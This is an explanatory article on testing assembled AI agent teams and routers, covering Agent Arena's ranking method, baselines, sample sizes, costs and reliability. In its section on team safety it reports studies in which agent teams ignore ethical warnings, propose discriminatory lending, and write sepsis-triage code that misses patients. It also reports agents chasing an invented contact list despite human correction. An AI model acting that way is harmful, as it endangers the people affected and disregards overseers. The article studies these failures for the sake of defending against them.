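Agent Arena, the voting site's ranking of agents, does not depend on deciding which part of a team deserves credit in any one session. Its method, which Arena introduced in June 2026, treats an agent as a set of components, such as an orchestrator model, helper agents and tools. The site draws each component at random and independently of the others. Over many sessions, those with one orchestrator should then resemble those with another in everything except the orchestrator. Without random draws, a model that users saved for their hardest tasks could look worse than it is.

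The outcomes in June were the ranking's five signals, three from users' reactions, which can miss faults that users don't notice, and two from the software environment. Arena calculates a separate ranking for each signal and averages the results. For each one, a component's score is

effect = average outcome with this component − average outcome with the baseline mix

The baseline is usually an equal mix of all the options. If three orchestrators succeed on 70%, 60% and 50% of tasks, the baseline is 60% and their effects are +10, 0 and −10 points. Adding a fourth that succeeds on 20% lowers the baseline to 50% and raises the others' effects to +20, +10 and 0. Their order stays the same, but an orchestrator's effect may rise simply because a weaker one was added.

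In August 2026, Arena gave scores as percentages and reported an effect of +12.19% for the leading model. On 18 November, it revised the signals and their definitions and introduced the Agent Arena Index. Four days later, the site had separate rankings for task outcome, steering, tool use, alignment, work, coding and chat. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 first with 1,487 points, 107 ahead of the runner-up. An assembler can't directly compare scores from before and after the November change.

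According to the June description, Arena varied only the orchestrator, although the method could cover every component. Its scores therefore measure how well different models direct the work within Arena's own software, and provide no evidence about which helper agents an assembler should choose.

### What the average leaves out

Random draws give a sound estimate of an orchestrator's average effect, but that average may not describe any team an assembler could build. Suppose orchestrators X and Y can each work with helper P or helper Q.

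| | With P | With Q | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator X | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Orchestrator Y | 55% | 65% | 60% |
| Average | 67.5% | 52.5% | 60% |

X and Y both average 60%, so both have an effect of zero. But X scores 25 points higher than Y with P and 25 points lower with Q. An assembler that already uses P and breaks the tie by price could choose Y and score 25 points lower than it would with X.

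P's effect is +7.5 points, so adding the separate effects predicts 67.5% for either orchestrator with P. The true result is 80% for X and 55% for Y, which are 12.5 points above and below the prediction. This gap is the interaction effect. Random draws make it possible to measure, but only if someone reports the results for each pair.

The tie also depends on the baseline mix. If 80% of sessions used P, X would average 72% and Y 57%, even though no team had become better or worse.

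Reporting results for each combination of model, helper and tools takes far more data than reporting averages. Arena's coding ranking of 22 November covered 69 models and 1,064,228 sessions. If each model could work with any one of ten helpers, there would be about 1,500 sessions per pair. Adding a choice of ten sets of tools would leave about 150 sessions per combination, and a success rate near 50% would then have a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

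## How to test a collective as a whole

Testers cannot work out a team's quality from its members' separate scores, so they have to run the team and judge the finished work. Even then, the team may look better than it is because the judge shares the assembler's biases, the team had a larger budget than its rival, or the test was too short. Careful testers remove these errors one at a time.

### One score to choose, another to judge

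An assembler that picks agents by a score will usually look good on that score. Testing the team on new tasks removes the part of its result that was due to luck, but not any bias in the score itself. Removing that bias takes a different kind of measurement.

Prompt-to-Leaderboard, a router trained on Chatbot Arena's votes, took first place on Chatbot Arena. Frick and colleagues collected 8,616 new comparisons for this test, so the router had not simply memorised old votes. First place shows that it could predict which model voters would prefer on new prompts, but not that its answers were more often correct. Any taste voters had for long or flattering answers would have influenced both the training votes and the test votes.

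Results on other benchmarks only partly answer this objection. On LiveBench, the test with checkable answers, the largest router effectively tied with the best single model, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 59.3 to 59.2. The smaller router that had come first on the arena scored 58.4, slightly below two versions of Claude. Both routers scored well above the 49.4 of a ChatGPT-4o version that Frick and colleagues list among the arena's top models. Training on votes therefore produced routers that were good at finding correct answers, but their lead on the arena did not carry over to LiveBench.

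Arena's *Introducing Max* reports a similar pattern for its own router, which came first in the votes but was only "on par with the current top models" on fixed benchmarks. Arena had not optimised it for those benchmarks.

When no checkable answers exist, a tester can at least repeat the test with a different judge. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026) first used DeepSeek-V3.1 both to label the training data and to score the results. It then retrained every router with labels from one model family and scored it with a judge from another. The ranking of the methods stayed the same, so the gains did not come from preferences peculiar to one judge. This check would not reveal a bias that both judges share.

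The baseline should also be chosen on data separate from the test data. In *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026) split each dataset in half, using one half to train routers and pick the best single model as the baseline, and the other only for the final test. Choosing the baseline or the router on the test half would have inflated its score through luck.

### What to compare the team with

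Suppose the assembler builds a team for market studies like the one on heat pumps, and a test produces these results.

| System | Successful studies | What a comparison with the team isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Assembled team | 72% | |
| Best single member, one attempt | 64% | The total gain from using a team |
| Best single member with the team's whole budget | 68% | The gain from combining agents instead of just spending more |
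| Random teams of the same size | 66% | The gain from the assembler's choice of members |
| Same team with another analyst | 71% | The original analyst's contribution to this team |

The team beats its best member by 8 points, but the lead halves when that member can use the same budget as the team, for example to make several attempts and a final check. Many studies of agent teams leave out this equal-budget comparison.

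The random teams need the same structure, instructions and budget as the assembled team, and the tester should average the scores of many of them. If they also scored 72%, the way the work is organised would explain the result, and there would be no need to select the agents. Replacing the analyst lowers the score by only 1 point, so a cheaper analyst might be good enough, although the loss could be larger in another team.

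Real routers often fail to beat the simplest baseline, which is to always use the best single model. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten routing methods using 21 datasets and 33 models. Several, including the commercial router OpenRouter, did no better than this baseline. Li and colleagues picked the best model in hindsight, which gives the baseline a small unfair advantage. The leading methods also scored close to a rule that sends every question in a dataset to the model that is best on that dataset, so they may have learned little more than to distinguish broad kinds of task, such as mathematics and programming.

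Studies of routers often include an oracle, a hypothetical router that picks a correct answer whenever any model in the pool gives one. Because the oracle sees the results before it chooses, its score is an upper limit for real routers, not a fair comparison. Shihab and colleagues calculated this limit for eight small models. On the MMLU exam, the best single model answered 60.7% of questions correctly, the best real router scored only 2.3 points higher, and the oracle reached 91.3%.

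Shihab and colleagues could not establish a gain on any of their four benchmarks after correcting for having picked the best of eleven policies. But eight of those policies each used a single model for every question, and the data were also consistent with gains of 12 to 21 points. With 200 to 300 questions, the tests were too small to settle whether the routers helped.

### Dating the result

A test result applies only to the team the tester ran. If a provider updates a model or a new agent joins the pool, the assembler may build a different team the next day. Arena therefore calls its comparison of Max with other models a "point-in-time snapshot" of the models available when it last trained and evaluated the router.

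A useful record gives the date, the list of candidates, the version of the assembler, and each member's model version, harness, instructions and tools. A product name is not enough, because versions sold under the same name may have different strengths. In the LiveBench results of Frick and colleagues, the June and October 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost the same overall score, but the June version scored 4.7 points higher in reasoning and the October version 3.3 points higher in coding. With fewer than 200 questions per subject on average, both gaps could be due to chance, but nobody could check this using a registry that merges the two versions.

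The tester can rerun a fixed sample of tasks after each change and run the full test only after larger ones. If the sample score drops sharply while every recorded version is the same, a provider may have altered a model or its settings without announcing it.

The assembler's own choices can also make its scores become outdated. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) cites research in which trained routers tended to settle on a small set of preferred models. Suppose 20 agents share 10,000 requests a month, and the leader gets 90% of them. The other 19 get about 53 each. If every agent succeeds on about 60% of its requests, the standard error of a success rate measured over one month is 0.5 percentage points for the leader and 6.7 for each of the others.

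If the others get no requests at all, an underrated agent's score never rises, while an overrated agent gets plenty of work and its score soon falls. As with newcomers in a marketplace, the assembler can reserve some work for underrated agents. Sending 5% of requests to agents picked at random would give each of them 25 a month.

### How many tasks are enough

In the example, the team's lead over its best member with an equal budget was 72% against 68%. Testers commonly accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does, which statisticians call 80% power. If each system runs on its own separate set of tasks, the number of tasks per system is

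n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk, and 0.84 corresponds to the 80% power. For success rates of 72% and 68%, n is about 2,060, so the test needs about 4,120 runs in total.

Running both systems on the same tasks usually requires far fewer. The number then depends on d, the share of tasks that only one of them completes:

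n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [d − (p₁ − p₂)²] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Share of tasks that only one system completes | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 42% (unrelated results) | 2,060 |
| 30% | 1,460 |
| 20% | 970 |
| 10% | 480 |

In the 20% row, only the team completes 12% of the tasks, and only the single agent completes another 8%. A short pilot before the full test can estimate the share of tasks that only one of the two completes.

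A paired comparison needs the result for every task. Li and colleagues note that *RouterArena* (2025), a public comparison of routers, reports only overall performance, so outsiders can't use its results for paired comparisons.

Many agent benchmarks have too few tasks to reliably detect a 4-point difference, even with pairing. The most sensitive of the seven that Srinivasan and Menzies analysed has 307 programming tasks, and the true gap must be 6.6 points for it to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Running 100 tasks ten times each can't replace running 1,000 different tasks, because the 100 may happen to suit one of the systems. Srinivasan and Menzies also warn that tasks from the same software project may be related, which would make the test less informative than one with the same number of unrelated tasks.

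Each comparison between the team and one of the four baselines could show a false success by chance. A tester who would announce success if the team beat any one baseline should therefore lower the accepted risk of a false success in each comparison from 5% to 1.25%. This raises the number of tasks needed by about 42%, from 970 to 1,380 in the 20% row.

### Cost, delay and bad runs

Agent Arena shows why success rates should be reported with costs. In autumn 2026, Arena's listings included these effects relative to its baseline mix, with costs from the previous 14 days.

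| Model and setting | Effect | Median cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) | +20.35% | $6.17 |
| GPT-6 Astra (Max) | +15.15% | $4.12 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (Max) | +13.72% | $0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (Max) | +5.13% | $0.19 |
| GPT-6 Luna (Low) | −4.80% | $0.01 |

GPT-6.1 Sol achieved two thirds of the effect of the leader, Opus, for about an eighth of the cost. At these prices, a test of 970 tasks would cost about $730 with Sol and $6,000 with Opus.

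Arena counts at most the first three tasks in each session when it averages cost. Later tasks cost more because the model has to process the earlier conversation again, and users have longer sessions with models they like, so averaging all tasks would make those models look more expensive. The limit makes the comparison between models fair, but a company whose staff work in long sessions will probably pay more per task than Arena's average.

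A median cost can also fail to reflect most of the spending. If 90 tasks cost $1 each and ten cost $30 each, the median is $1 but the average is $3.90. Arena also offers the 25th and 95th percentiles, which help show this spread, but a budget depends on the average.

A team's cost has to include the orchestrator, the checks and the failed attempts. Suppose the market-study team costs $4 per study and one attempt by its best member costs $1. Over 100 studies, the team completes eight more than that member and costs $300 more, or $37.50 per additional success. That may be worth paying for a manufacturer planning a factory but not for a student.

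Published costs can be badly wrong. Srinivasan and Menzies recalculated the cost of one run that a leaderboard had listed at $1,789.67 and got $180.13. The leaderboard had apparently counted reused text twice. Outdated prices made other runs look five times as expensive as they were. A tester who saves the amounts of new input, reused input and output can recalculate the cost whenever prices change.

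Delay should be measured until the user can use the result. For chat, Arena measures how soon Max's answer begins, but for web development it measures the total time, because the user sees nothing until the page is finished. Total time is also the right measure for most teams. If three agents work in parallel, the delay depends on the slowest one, but the customer pays for all three.

Two teams with the same average can also differ in reliability. Suppose one team always completes the same 72 of 100 tasks, while another has a 72% chance of completing each task. Over three runs, the first team completes 72 tasks all three times, but the second completes only about 37 tasks all three times. Users of the first team can learn which tasks to avoid. A tester needs repeated runs to tell the teams apart, and should report a low percentile as well as the average, particularly where a bad run could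 hurt someone.

### Safe members, unsafe team

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with teams running on the same model and doing the same jobs. In ten consulting tasks, harmful advice could serve the client's goal. For example, a bank could raise its profits through discriminatory lending. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams' proposals scored higher for business value and lower for ethics. On a scale from 0 to 1, human raters who did not know which system had written each proposal gave the teams an average ethics score of 0.38 and the single agents 0.72.

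The teams acted less ethically than single agents partly because of how their members communicated. Some agents raised ethical concerns by email, but others, busy with their own subtasks, ignored the messages and later stopped writing to the agents who had sent them. An assembler that scored these teams only on business value would have chosen them over the more ethical single agents. The gap nearly vanished in the consulting tasks with Opus 4.5 and was mostly absent with two GPT models.

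*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) examined the cause more closely. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500 and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000.

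The test had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. No program could both catch 27 of those cases and stay within the cost limit, because catching that many costs at least $1,445 per patient, while the limit allows treatment for only 14 patients. The result therefore shows which goal the agents put first.

A single agent wrote the whole program, while in the team, a project manager divided the work among eight programmers, who could not message one another. The researchers typically ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught about 17 fewer of the 28 patients than the single agent's, a drop of 59 percentage points. The drop was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

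The models ranked in a different order on a second task, a news recommender that could attract more readers by promoting misinformation. Mythos Preview dropped least, by 3 points, while the other four models dropped by 12 to 17. Passing one team-level safety test is therefore weak evidence of how a team will do on the next, even with the same model in the same team.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent stays within its own subtask and leaves the safety of the whole to others. Across all models in the sepsis task, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The difference shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. A language model identified these behaviours from the transcripts and had to quote evidence, but its input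 included how each run had ended, which may have influenced its judgements. In the news task, the same explanation held consistently for only one model.

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, one programmer with the authority to change any part of the program. With this remedy, teams did as well as single agents on the sepsis task, even in the worst tenth of runs. But with Opus 4.6, the news team still scored 8 points below the single agent.

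Both studies used tasks with a built-in conflict between safety and profit, so they don't show how often teams cause harm in ordinary work. Each team also ran on a single model, but an automatically assembled team may mix models from several companies. A safety test should therefore use the team's real members, roles and permissions.

Some failures also take time to develop. Reid and colleagues describe four agents that were organising an event when one of them invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent created an empty file with the list's name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for it over four days, although people repeatedly told them it was not real. A test of short questions would have missed this.

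Reid and colleagues recommend running the complete system in a closed environment and breaking parts of it. In the market-study team, a tester could corrupt the searcher's table, make the analyst unavailable or have two tools return contradictory figures, then check whether the error reaches the final report.

### RouteJudge

In *RouteJudge*, Lai, Hu and Ye (2026) try to measure preference, cost and type of task together. On their public site, a user enters a request and a spending limit. Each router then picks one model from the same pool of affordable models. The site shows the user answers from the two models that the most routers picked, without naming the models. The user chooses one answer, declares a tie or rejects both.

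Each router gets the score of the model it picked. A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5, and a loss or a rejection of both answers as 0. A router whose model was not shown gets no score, and the site reports how often each router took part. The site also records the cost, the delay and the type of task, so researchers can check, for example, whether a router does well only on expensive programming requests.

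In this design, all the routers face the same request, pool and budget, which removes one common source of unfairness. But showing the most popular picks favors routers that agree with the majority. If only one router finds the model that can solve a hard problem, users will probably never see that answer. Li and colleagues found that current routers are especially weak on such problems. When at most three of 20 models had the right answer, two of the leading routers found it less than a quarter of the time.

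RouteJudge also hides cost and delay while users vote, so the price doesn't influence their view of the answer. The votes therefore don't show whether users would have paid more for the answer they preferred.

By 8 June 2026, the site had only 109 votes for 19 routers. Even a router that took part in every vote would have a standard error of almost 5 percentage points on its win rate, and many routers took part in fewer votes, so their errors would be larger. Lai and colleagues call the ranking an initial snapshot. The same method could test teams if users voted on the teams' finished work, but each vote would take longer and cost more.

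### Teams that no test can cover

Testing every team is too expensive even for a small pool of agents. Twenty agents can form 1,140 teams of three, and running 970 tasks at $4 each for every team would cost about $4.4 million. That would test only one way of dividing the work. Changing one agent would make the results for 171 of those teams out of date.

A tester can instead send a random sample of real requests to the assembler and judge the teams it builds. This estimates the assembler's average quality reliably but provides little information about rare teams. If nine of the 1,140 teams were unsafe, a random sample of 300 teams would miss all nine about 6% of the time, even if the tester recognised every unsafe team in the sample.

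Testing each agent with a few partners can miss unsafe pairs. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) constructs two numbered series of agents that are safe on every input when they work alone. An agent from one series becomes unsafe only when it works with its same-numbered counterpart in the other. With 100 agents in each series, an agent could pass its tests with 99 partners and fail with the last. Because these agents are artificial, the proof shows that such failures are possible but doesn't show that they are common.

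In an open marketplace, some future partners don't exist yet, and others can change without notice. Reid and colleagues add that agents adapt to one another and that the same starting point can lead to different results, so even a tested team may behave differently in use.

An operator can reduce the problem by limiting the assembler to teams that have passed a test. Testing 20 teams of three at the same prices would cost about $78,000. The assembler would lose some good combinations, and whenever an agent changed, the operator would have to retest every approved team that includes it.
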